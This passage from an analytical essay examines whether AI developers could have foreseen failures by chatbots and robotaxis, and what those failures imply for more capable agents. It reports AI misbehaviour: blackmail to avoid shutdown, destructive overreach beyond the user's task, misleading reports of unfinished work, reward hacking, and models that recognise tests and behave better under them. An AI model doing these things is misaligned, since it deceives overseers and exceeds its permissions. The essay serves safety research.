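The kind of input was on record in 14 of the 16 rows, and the exact input in only about six. But the first count depends on how broadly one defines a kind. "Something unexpected in the road" covers every crash in the table and is too broad to help a tester. A fairer standard is whether someone who had never heard of the failure could have written a test from the description. Both "users will try to make it post Nazi slogans" and "a person is lying against the car after a collision" meet that standard.

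The difference between foreseeing a whole accident and foreseeing one part of it matters most for Cruise. Nobody would have written a test for the full sequence of events in San Francisco, but a test with a person under the car would have covered the part where the car dragged the pedestrian.

The Claude row is harder to settle. Checking whether a test machine can reach the internet takes seconds, so the open connection was easy to find. It is much less clear whether a competent developer would have tested how a model behaves when it wrongly believes everything around it is simulated, because there was little public precedent before 2026.

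In six rows, the developer had named the kind of input, but the system still failed on it. For example, Waymo had a rule for school buses, and Uber had trained its drivers to look out for jaywalkers. In these cases, someone needed to check what the system did with inputs the developer had already listed, because a longer list would not have helped.

### Knowing how it turned out

Anyone who fills in such a table already knows which inputs caused trouble. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 psychology paper, describes experiments on how knowing the outcome affects people's judgement. Students read a passage of about 150 words on a historical event or a patient in therapy, then estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a sentence saying which outcome had happened, and for three of those groups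 the sentence was false.

One passage was about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Students who did not know the result put the probability of a British victory at 34% on average, while those who read that the British had won put it at 57%. Fischhoff ran the experiment six times, which produced 24 such comparisons. In every one, students gave an outcome a higher probability if they had read that it happened. The average increase was 10.8 percentage points.

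The students also rated how relevant each statement in the passage was. Those who believed the British had won gave 5.8 out of 7 to the remark that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won gave it 4.1. Knowing the outcome may also make the complaint about Sydney on Microsoft's forum seem more important. It reads like a clear warning now, but in November 2022 it was one odd post on a large support site.

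In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked people who knew an outcome to answer as if they did not, and they still overestimated what they would have known. So trying to be fair is probably not enough to avoid hindsight bias. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists a successful replication of the work from 2021, with 890 participants and an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations, and two failures, from 2024 and 2025, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

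Fischhoff estimated that learning an outcome roughly doubled its perceived odds. That would raise a 10% chance to about 18%, which is hardly enough to make a surprise look inevitable. But the students in his experiment were shown all four possible outcomes, whereas a developer before release has to think of a failure before judging how likely it is. Someone who reads about the failure afterward doesn't have to think of it, so hindsight may well distort judgments of real failures more than it did in the experiment.

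Relying on evidence from before the release stops critics from inventing warnings afterwards, but they can still cite only the warnings that came true. Suppose a team lists 400 kinds of input that might cause trouble, and four of them later do. Critics can point to those four, but the other 396 caused no trouble. To judge the team's foresight fairly, we should count the work of testing the whole list. At a day per entry, that is 400 days of work, or four weeks for 20 testers. A company with a hundred million users can manage that for a chatbot. Testing a car takes more work, because one entry may need a closed track and hundreds of variations.

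### The failures that testing caught

The table leaves out failures that developers prevented. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model had shown high levels of deception. It was also willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back. Researchers had raised the concerns during internal testing, and OpenAI had planned to release the model in October (CNA, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*).

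The public heard about this catch because OpenAI gave up a model. When a test finds a smaller fault, engineers usually just fix it. Suppose developers' products contain 1,000 foreseeable faults and five that nobody could have foreseen. Tests catch 980 of the foreseeable faults and none of the others, so 25 reach the public, 80% of them foreseeable. A reader who sees only these 25 might conclude that developers ignore obvious risks, although they caught 98% of the foreseeable faults.

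For the same reason, 14 rows out of 16 is not an estimate of how often AI failures are foreseeable or how well companies test. The choice of cases probably also raises the figure, because investigators and reporters tend to have searched well-documented failures for earlier warnings.

### What a standard and a law require

ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), a road-vehicle standard on the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), covers cars that work as their makers specified but are still dangerous. A *triggering condition* is the specific condition that sets off the dangerous behaviour, and the weakness it exposes is a *functional insufficiency*. This may be a gap in the specification, such as an uncommon road sign that nobody included, or a technical limit, such as the range of a sensor.

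The standard divides scenarios into known and unknown, and into hazardous and not hazardous. According to Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024), in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*, the developer must evaluate the known hazardous scenarios explicitly and modify the system until the risk is acceptable. For the unknown hazardous scenarios, it must show through statistical testing that the remaining risk is low enough. It must also define, before release, how it will monitor the cars in use.

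Under this standard, "nobody could have foreseen it" is an incomplete defence, because the developer must also make an argument about scenarios it has not thought of. Good–Turing estimation, a simple statistical method, can help with part of that argument. If a sample of n inputs contains s kinds that appeared exactly once, the chance that the next input is of a kind not yet seen is about s/n. If the car-park company photographs 10,000 arrivals and finds 12 kinds of obstruction that appear once each, about 0.12% of future arrivals should show a new kind of obstruction. The estimate works only if the sample comes from real use throughout the year, and it does not predict how the software will handle the new obstructions.

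The standard does not prescribe such a measure. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) notes that the standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk but none for determining how many hazardous scenarios exist or how likely they are. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) objects that the standard assumes developers can write a complete enough specification before deployment. Waymo had to broaden its description of the problem twice during its year on the freeways, which supports that objection.

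The ISO standard also requires developers to address reasonably foreseeable misuse, which can come from overconfidence in the system. One of its examples is a driver who falls asleep while using a hands-free Level 2 system. Tesla's argument that the driver is responsible would not meet this requirement. However, ISO published the standard in 2022 and its predecessor in 2019, after the release of the first version of Autopilot and the crash in Tempe. The standard excludes cyberattacks and deliberate abuse, so it would not cover the attack on Tay even if it applied to chatbots.

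*Article 3* of the EU AI Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use of a system outside its intended purpose that could reasonably be expected from people or from other systems that interact with it. The definition does not exclude users who mean harm, so it might cover the attack on Tay. It also leaves "reasonably foreseeable" undefined. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes that the measures required of a provider should depend on how severe and how uncertain the risk is. Under that proposal, a carmaker would have to look harder for rare inputs than the provider of a search engine whose worst answers are silly.

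The duty to anticipate such misuse is part of the Act's rules for high-risk systems, which do not apply yet. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for stand-alone systems, such as those used in employment or credit assessment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to National Law Review. For AI built into products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the rules now apply from 2 August 2028 (Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). Even then, the rules would cover few of the systems in the table, since a general chatbot is not high-risk merely because people ask it for advice, and cars mostly have their own legislation.

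### Forecasting rare failures from a small sample

The rule of three gives an upper limit on a failure rate after a series of tests with no failures. Jones and colleagues try to make a better forecast by using how close each test came to failing. A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so a question that got a safe answer once may get a harmful one on the five-hundredth attempt. Jones and colleagues call the chance of a harmful answer to a given question its *elicitation probability*, p.

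1. Draw a sample of questions, say 1,000, from the mix that users will ask.
2. Estimate p for each question, either by collecting many answers or by reading the probability that the model assigns to a particular harmful answer.
3. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
4. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, where S is the share of questions that score at least ψ.
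5. To forecast the worst of n questions, set S to 1/n, solve for ψ, and convert it back into a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. The far end of many distributions has one of a few standard shapes. Jones and colleagues assume one called the Gumbel, which makes the line straight.

As an invented example, suppose one question in 100 has a p of at least 10^−4, and one in 1,000 has a p of at least 10^−3. Multiplying the number of questions by ten reduces the exponent from 4 to 3, or to three quarters of its size. On a straight line, every further factor of ten does the same, so the exponent falls to 2.25 for 10,000 questions and about 1.69 for 100,000. The worst of 100,000 questions would then have a p of about 2%, producing a harmful answer about once in fifty attempts, compared with once in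 a thousand for the worst question in the test.

Even if no single question is likely to produce a harmful answer, the risk adds up over many questions. If each of 100,000 questions has a 0.003% chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is about 95%.

Jones and colleagues tested the forecasts mainly on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a model write 100,000 requests for each substance, made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of them, and compared the forecasts with the results for up to 90,000. The forecast for the worst request was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 requests to predict 90,000. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. This is good for such a long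 extrapolation, but the forecasts are still rough. When the forecast is 2%, the true value might be anywhere from 0.2% to 20%, and is sometimes outside that range.

The forecasts hold only if the test questions come from the same mix as the questions the model receives in deployment. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers adapt and that people will use models in new settings, either of which could change that mix. Someone must also define the harmful behaviour in advance so that its occurrences can be counted.

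Most of the failures in the table don't meet these assumptions. The method would probably have caught none of the 16 by itself, because hardly any was a rare result on an input that the developer was already testing and scoring. Google Photos may be an exception, if its test photos included enough Black people and the mistake was just uncommon.

Repeated sampling is more useful for a problem like the one OpenAI had with GPT-5.6 Sol. In the earlier example, 100,000 messages included only about 50 with signs of suicidal thinking, too few to reveal that the bad-reply rate had tripled from 1% to 3%. If OpenAI collected 100 replies to each of those 50 messages, it would expect 50 bad replies from the old model and 150 from the new one. That difference would be easy to detect, though it would describe only those 50 messages.

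### Replaying real conversations

A developer can test a model on recent user conversations rather than an invented mix of inputs. Williams and colleagues replay ChatGPT conversations through an unreleased model, then use an automated audit to find new kinds of misbehaviour in the replies and graders to count the known kinds. After release, they run the same graders on real traffic to check how well the earlier counts predicted the model's misbehaviour.

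OpenAI tested its forecasts on about 1.3 million conversations and 20 kinds of misbehaviour. It reports that the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of ten in 100,000 might be forecast as 15. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator but presents this as a web search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2.

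Overall, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. Many rates did stay about the same, and for those a forecast can only add error. In the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replay was more accurate than that assumption in 8. Categories with changes this large matter most for a release decision, but a developer does not know beforehand which ones they will be.

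Most of the large errors came from differences between the replay software and the real product, such as how tools behaved, rather than from changes in what users asked. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging because engineers can fix their own software more easily than they can predict users. However, the four models were closely related, and a product with new abilities could change what people ask far more than these models did.

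Replayed conversations are also hard for the model to distinguish from real ones. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of them as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and nearly 100% of traditional tests. A model that classifies a conversation as a test may behave better than it would with users.

For agents, Williams and colleagues replayed about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, with another model imitating the tools. When the imitating model had the original files and records, a judge could no longer distinguish the imitation from the real thing. The records help less when the new agent takes a different path from the old one, as it does when it enters a stranger's computer.

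Replay suits failures in which the inputs stayed the same and the software changed. It would probably have caught the problem with Grok's update, and Waymo could have run an equivalent test using recorded encounters with school buses. It would have caught ChatGPT's flattery only if a grader had counted flattery or auditors had recognised it. For Bing, Microsoft could have replayed long conversations from its trial in India. Replay would have helped little with Tay, because the attacks on it had not yet happened, or with Claude, because its ordinary conversations are very different from a 30-hour hacking exercise.

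OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. In a service with a billion messages a day, a failure at that rate would happen 5,000 times daily.

OpenAI also looks for problems after release. In a post on its alignment blog, it describes using AI judges to search past conversations for points where the user's mood worsens, and then to assess whether ChatGPT caused the change. This method might have flagged Bing's quarrels, but it would be poor at finding flattery, because flattery tends to put people in a good mood.

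### Releasing in stages

In a staged release, a developer gives the new version to a small share of users and widens access if nothing goes wrong. The developer doesn't have to list the inputs in advance, because the users supply them. Microsoft adopted this approach for its bots after Tay.

The size of the first stage matters. On the earlier assumptions about Bing, a million users would have had about 150 hostile conversations a month, ten thousand would have had 1.5, and a thousand would have had 0.15, which means a 14% chance of at least one. A few dozen people paid to keep talking for two hours would have been a better test than a thousand ordinary users.

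A small first stage of a release reduces the evidence of a fault along with the harm. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations linked to its faulty school-bus release, which reached most of the fleet. If that release had gone to a tenth of the cars over the same period, Waymo might have learned of one citation. It could have compensated by reviewing every encounter with a school bus during the first stage instead of relying on police citations.

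Grok is the clearest case in which a staged release would have helped. Its offensive replies were so public and frequent that people noticed them within a day, so a trial on a tenth of its replies would probably have exposed the fault with much less damage. ChatGPT's A/B test was also a first stage, but it failed because users liked the responses they got. Google had tried AI Overviews on a share of live traffic without catching the glue advice. A private trial of Tay would not have attracted the people who wanted to embarrass Microsoft in public. As Jones and colleagues note, a beta test does not deal with changes over time, so a trial in summer would not show how a system handles snow.

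On public roads, the first stage exposes people who never agreed to take part. The woman in Tempe died during a test programme.

### Learning from other developers' failures

Companies can use incident databases to anticipate inputs that took another company by surprise. The AI Incident Database, MITRE's catalogue of attacks and NHTSA's recall filings can all serve this purpose. According to Reichenbächer and colleagues, ISO 21448 similarly suggests using field experience and accident data to find triggering conditions and plan tests.

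A developer who had searched such records could have learned about Tay's problem from Coca-Cola's, Grok's from Tay's, and Cruise's from the NTSB report on Tempe. Finding Cruise's problem would have taken careful reading, because the renewed contact with the woman's body was a detail in a report about something else. Records would have helped much less with ChatGPT's flattery, because OpenAI already had its own warnings, or with Claude, because there was little to find.

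Whether a team could have foreseen an input depends largely on how people described earlier incidents. An entry titled "Coca-Cola tweets *Mein Kampf*" looks irrelevant to a team building a chatbot. If it were titled "Software republishes strangers' words from a company's account", the same team could quickly write a test from it. Databases that rely on news reports often lack the cause because the company has not published it.

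They also don't record how much each product is used, so ten entries about one product and two about another may only mean that the first has more users. A developer can use the entries to decide what to test, but not to estimate how often a product will fail.

Records of past failures help only if companies disclose them in time. Anthony Garvan didn't publish the story of his game's corrupted bot until the day after Tay launched. OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 was more useful because it prompted Anthropic to check its own test runs for intrusions, and Anthropic found some.

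## Do these failures foreshadow misbehaviour by more capable agents

Tay could only write and a robotaxi can only drive, which limits the harm such systems can do. AI agents can already do much more, such as running programs on a company's computers, and their developers also release them without testing every input.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes the standard that a very capable agent would have to meet. He is concerned with systems that outperform people at important tasks, make plans, and understand how gaining power would help those plans succeed. He calls a system *practically aligned* if it never pursues unintended goals on the inputs it will actually receive, and *fully aligned* if it never does so on any input that the laws of physics allow.

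Developers can make a system practically aligned by getting it to behave well on more inputs, by keeping other inputs from reaching it, as Microsoft did when it capped Bing conversations, or by doing both. The less developers can predict or control the inputs, the closer the system must come to full alignment.

In a later essay, *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith concentrates on dangerous inputs, those that give an AI an opportunity to go rogue. Most of an agent's work offers no such opportunity, so behaving well on dangerous inputs is an easier standard to meet than behaving well on every input. But developers can't safely test an agent by giving it a real chance to cause a catastrophe, so it has to behave well the first time it gets one.

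An argument from the consumer failures to a catastrophe would need five claims:

1. Developers of chatbots and cars failed to test properly some of the inputs that their systems later received.
2. Developers of capable agents will miss some inputs too.
3. On some of those inputs, an agent will competently pursue something its developers did not want.
4. It will sometimes do so by taking access, money or control that nobody gave it.
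5. People will not stop it in time to prevent lasting harm.

The cases establish the first claim and make the second likely. The kind of input that triggered most of the failures was already on record, so the cases don't show that developers cannot know the inputs in advance. A more careful company could have done better, but the argument only requires that testing miss some inputs.

How much the number of dangerous inputs matters depends on why the agent behaves well. Suppose an agent will receive 200 kinds of dangerous input and has a 99% chance of behaving well on each. If those chances are independent, it has only a 13% chance of behaving well on all 200. If it behaves well on each for the same reason, such as having the goal its developers intended, it is almost as likely to behave well on all 200 as on any one.

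### Mistakes and wrong goals

Carlsmith counts behaviour as misaligned only if it comes from a problem with the system's objectives. A trading program that tries to make money but buys the wrong shares has made a mistake, like an employee who gives a bad presentation. An employee who steals from the company may be competent but has the wrong goal.

CoinRun, a simple video game, has become a standard illustration of the difference. The player starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then tested it on levels where the coin could be anywhere. The agent still competently reached the right-hand end but often missed the coin.

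The researchers rewarded the intended goal, since only the coin earned points. But the coin was at the end of every training level (levels with it elsewhere had p_k = 0), so an agent that pursued the coin would have scored the same as one that headed for the end. Training therefore did not favour the intended goal.

More varied training reduced the problem. In a replication described in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), training with coins placed anywhere in the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to pursue coins anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) describes another method that let an agent learn the right goal without reward information from the new levels, although the agent did have to practise on them. Encouragingly, the developers did not have to train on every possible coin position, but they did have to know that position mattered, which is much easier to see in a game than in an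 office.

Most of the consumer failures were mistakes. Autopilot did not detect the trailer, Uber's software mispredicted a pedestrian's path, and Google's system took a joke for advice. These mistakes provide little evidence about whether a capable agent would pursue a wrong goal. ChatGPT's flattery is closer to pursuing a wrong goal, since its training had rewarded users' approval and the model became good at winning it. Waymo's school-bus fault is hard to classify, because the car competently followed a sensible aim at the wrong moment. Carlsmith doubts that mistakes will always be easy to distinguish from the pursuit of wrong goals.

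Evidence from recent agents is more relevant. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that its internal activity indicated awareness that these actions were transgressive. If that reading is right, the actions were not ordinary mistakes. They were not evidence of a secret long-term plan either, since the model was doing the user's task. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes agents that played down problems and wrote reports that convinced reviewers unfinished work was complete. These are one user's observations, so they don't show how common such behaviour is.

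An AI system with a wrong goal could do serious harm without trying to gain power. Carlsmith imagines, for example, a system that should supply electricity to two towns but supplies only one in certain storms. He still expects many capable agents with wrong goals to seek power, because money, computers and freedom from interference are useful for almost any goal. In an OpenAI experiment he cites, agents playing hide-and-seek learned to seize and lock movable blocks without being directly rewarded for it.

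Carlsmith treats this as an empirical claim that could be false, for instance if training reliably stops agents from considering such plans. The chatbots and cars provide almost no evidence either way, because they had little power to gain. The closest evidence is the 2026 security tests, in which Claude models broke into outsiders' systems to finish a task. Anthropic had told those models to hack something, so the incidents are weaker evidence about how models behave in ordinary work. Even so, that September Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, from "very low" to "low", citing the uncertainty the incidents had created.

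### Whether a more capable agent would know better

Because a more capable model can work out what its developers would have wanted, it may cope with an input that nobody listed. An experienced human driver doesn't need a rule about vans that block the view of a police officer. Better understanding should also prevent many of these mistakes, such as advising people to eat rocks.

Carlsmith expects capable systems to understand what people want, since they would not be very useful otherwise, but he is concerned about whether they will pursue it. The CoinRun agent probably had no representation of what its trainers intended. A modern language model could explain their intention perfectly well and, after similar training, still run to the end of the level. When Anthropic asked one of the models from the security tests who had authorised its attack, it readily answered that nobody had.

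*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) examines models that exploit loopholes in a task to score highly in ways its designers did not intend. Models did this slightly more often when they reasoned more, though the size of the effect varied a great deal between models.

More capable agents will therefore probably fail on fewer of the inputs that testing did not cover, but a larger share of the remaining failures may come from wrong goals. A falling failure rate would be evidence that agents are more competent, but it might be very weak evidence that they have the right goals.

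### Inputs that an agent creates

An agent creates many of its own inputs, because each action determines what it sees next. If it searches a folder, the contents become an input, and if it emails a supplier, the reply becomes one too.

An agent's mix of inputs (q_k) can therefore change when its developer releases a better model, even if users ask for the same things. Suppose that an agent misuses passwords in 2% of the tasks in which it finds one. The old model gets far enough to find a password in only one task in 1,000. The new model is more persistent and does so in one task in ten. The rate of misuse rises from one task in 50,000 to one in 500, although the new model is no more likely than the old one to misuse a password it has found.

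Records of an older model's work would badly underestimate the risk of misbehaviour by a more persistent new model. The developer could test the new model in a realistic imitation of a company's systems, but the imitation would have to include whatever the model might reach. Carlsmith adds that an agent with enough influence changes the world around it, so even an accurate imitation could go out of date.

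### Recognising a test

The arithmetic of testing at the start depends on a system failing equally often on a given kind of input in tests and in use (the same f_k). This is true of a number-plate camera but may not be true of a model that recognises a test and behaves differently because of it. Weighting the test results to match real use would not correct this, because the measured failure rates would be wrong.

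Even very simple programs can develop such behaviour. Carlsmith cites an experiment by the computer scientist Charles Ofria, who simulated evolution and wanted to stop his digital organisms from multiplying too quickly. He ran each mutant in a separate test environment and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to stop copying themselves in the test environment.

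Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 language models could recognise tests in *EvalDetectBench*. They collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model up to five questions about each one, such as whether the exchange served a real need or assessed the model. They scored the models by AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A score of 0.8 means the model rates a random test as more test-like than a random real exchange about 80% of the time.

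The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model did best in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, and Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score overall. The researchers treat these figures as an upper limit on what models notice without being asked. This interpretation assumes the models answered honestly, which nobody has checked.

A model's output is a poor guide to whether it has noticed that it is being tested. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) found that they could use the internal activity of each of six open models to distinguish test questions from ordinary conversations better than chance. Yet on questions from an honesty test, at most about 6% of any model's answers contained even a weak hint that it suspected a test.

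A model that recognises tests imperfectly could still distort their results. Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests and mistakes 20% of real conversations for tests. It misbehaves in 1% of the conversations it thinks are real and never in those it thinks are tests. It would misbehave about once in 1,000 tests but eight times in 1,000 real conversations. The tests would understate the rate of misbehaviour eightfold, although a developer who investigated the single test failure might still discover the problem.

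### Whether recognising a test changes behaviour

Experiments have produced different results on how often models act on this recognition. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews several of them. Schoen and colleagues added or removed remarks about being tested in a model's written reasoning, which changed how often it acted covertly. Abdelnabi and Salem changed models' behaviour by adjusting their internal activity, but the size and direction of the effect varied between models. Knecht and colleagues edited the reasoning of open models and found at most small effects on their answers.

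These results may conflict partly because a remark such as "this looks like a test" can reflect what a model has noticed without influencing what it does next. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) finds only a weak link between detecting a test and acting differently, though it studies the behaviour in depth in just one model. Other studies, summarised in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026), associate such remarks with more refusals and higher safety scores. Blatantly harmful requests could explain this association, because they both look like tests and are easy to refuse.

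The best-known case is Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda says the model seemed never to misbehave in Anthropic's misalignment tests, but it had recognised them as tests. The share of tests in which the model said it was being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training, according to the system card cited by Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues.

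Anthropic now checks whether a model recognises that it is being tested without mentioning it. For Mythos 5.2, researchers used tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge scored each test transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model's awareness of being tested was connected to a concrete choice it made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts reached that score, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

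That objection is fair. A model that thinks it is being tested might behave well because it expects to be graded, or badly because it believes that nothing in a simulation is real, as some of the Claude models apparently did in the security tests. Readers cannot correct a test score for this effect until developers report its size and direction. Heidari and colleagues note that one outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable.

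More realistic tests would help. OpenAI found that a new model could barely distinguish replayed ChatGPT conversations from real ones. But disguising a test is harder when an agent can spend many hours inspecting files, dates and network connections.

### How far alignment training carries over

Developers would not need to predict every input if good behaviour learned in some situations carried over to very different ones. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found in *Teaching Claude Why* that it sometimes does. Their experiments followed earlier work in which models in fictional dilemmas sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down.

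Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehaviour on one test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from facing a dilemma oneself. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs also helped, as did training on documents about Anthropic's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should act and why. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. A developer who only repeated the original test would have mistaken this narrow fix for a broad one.

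In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, OpenAI trained a model on documents that portrayed AI as either aligned or misaligned. The documents about misaligned AI made the model behave worse on tests that resembled them, but this effect tended to disappear after further training in reasoning. On more realistic chat and agent tests, the choice of documents made little difference. This is discouraging for efforts to teach good behaviour with such documents, but somewhat reassuring about the harm that bad ones can do.

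Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) offer a possible explanation for such mixed results. They trained models first on documents about the developer's rules for them, then on examples of good behaviour. Two models trained on identical examples could adopt different values, depending on the documents used in the first stage. Examples of good behaviour may fit several sets of values, much as the training levels in CoinRun fitted two different goals. Explaining the reasons for the behaviour can make a model more likely to adopt one of those sets.

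Kutasov and colleagues' result is therefore compatible with OpenAI's. Broad transfer seems possible with the right training, but OpenAI's documents did not produce it in the model the company tested. Kutasov and colleagues' experiment would be more convincing if it had measured behaviour in real use, because a model that recognises fictional dilemmas as tests could improve on them without improving elsewhere. The separate audits make that less likely.

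For now, developers have good reason to explain values to a model as well as train it on examples, but no good reason to assume that the training has worked on inputs nobody tried.

### Whether people would have time to correct it

Arvind Narayanan, who criticised Microsoft's release of Bing, and Sayash Kapoor take a calmer view of AI in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which they consider normal technologies even though both transformed society. In slides about the essay, Narayanan emphasises the large gap between a model and a useful product. If it takes time to turn a new ability into something people rely on, there is also time to find its faults. To protect against catastrophes, *AI as Normal Technology* recommends resilience rather than a plan that depends on preventing every failure.

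Many of the consumer cases fit this view. Microsoft took Tay offline within a day, OpenAI withdrew its flattering model within a week, and Waymo can update every car within days. Carlsmith also expects companies to catch obvious faults because of commercial pressure. He argues that if cleaning robots tended to kill cats, we should expect companies to have trouble selling them, rather than widespread cat deaths.

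Tesla was slower to address Autopilot's problems. It recalled two million cars more than seven years after Joshua Brown's death, although investigators had identified the problem with inattentive drivers by 2017. The cases also can't show how many faults went unnoticed, because a failure had to be noticed to be included.

Capable agents could make correction harder in several ways, one of which is the speed at which a failure grows. A chatbot that gives 100 bad answers an hour has given 2,400 after a day. If an agent could copy itself, and the number of copies doubled every two hours, there would be 4,096 of them after a day. Growth would slow at some point because the copies would need computers to run on, but a response that came a day late would allow much more harm than it did with Tay. Carlsmith compares such a failure to an engineered virus escaping from a laboratory, as opposed to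 a plane crash, where the damage is contained.

Some actions also cannot be undone. A company can restore a deleted database if it kept a copy, but it cannot make published medical records private again. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses reversible and irreversible threats separately. It judges that safeguards are likely to prevent either kind from causing a catastrophe through the company's own use of its models. One limitation it lists is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

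Early, minor misbehaviour should give developers a warning, and the incidents of 2026 have already prompted new tests. But Carlsmith points out that agents that are better at predicting consequences will misbehave less where they expect people to catch them. Fewer incidents could then mean either that developers have solved the problem or that agents have become better at hiding their misbehaviour. Monitoring can improve too, so agents won't necessarily succeed in hiding it.

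Developers can keep an agent's mistakes correctable by giving it only reversible tasks at first and limiting how fast it can act and what it can copy. They can then widen its permissions as its record improves. This is a sensible precaution, and normal practice with new employees, but the record covers only the permissions the agent has already had. A year of work on databases that its developer could restore provides no direct evidence of what the agent would do with a database that nobody could restore.
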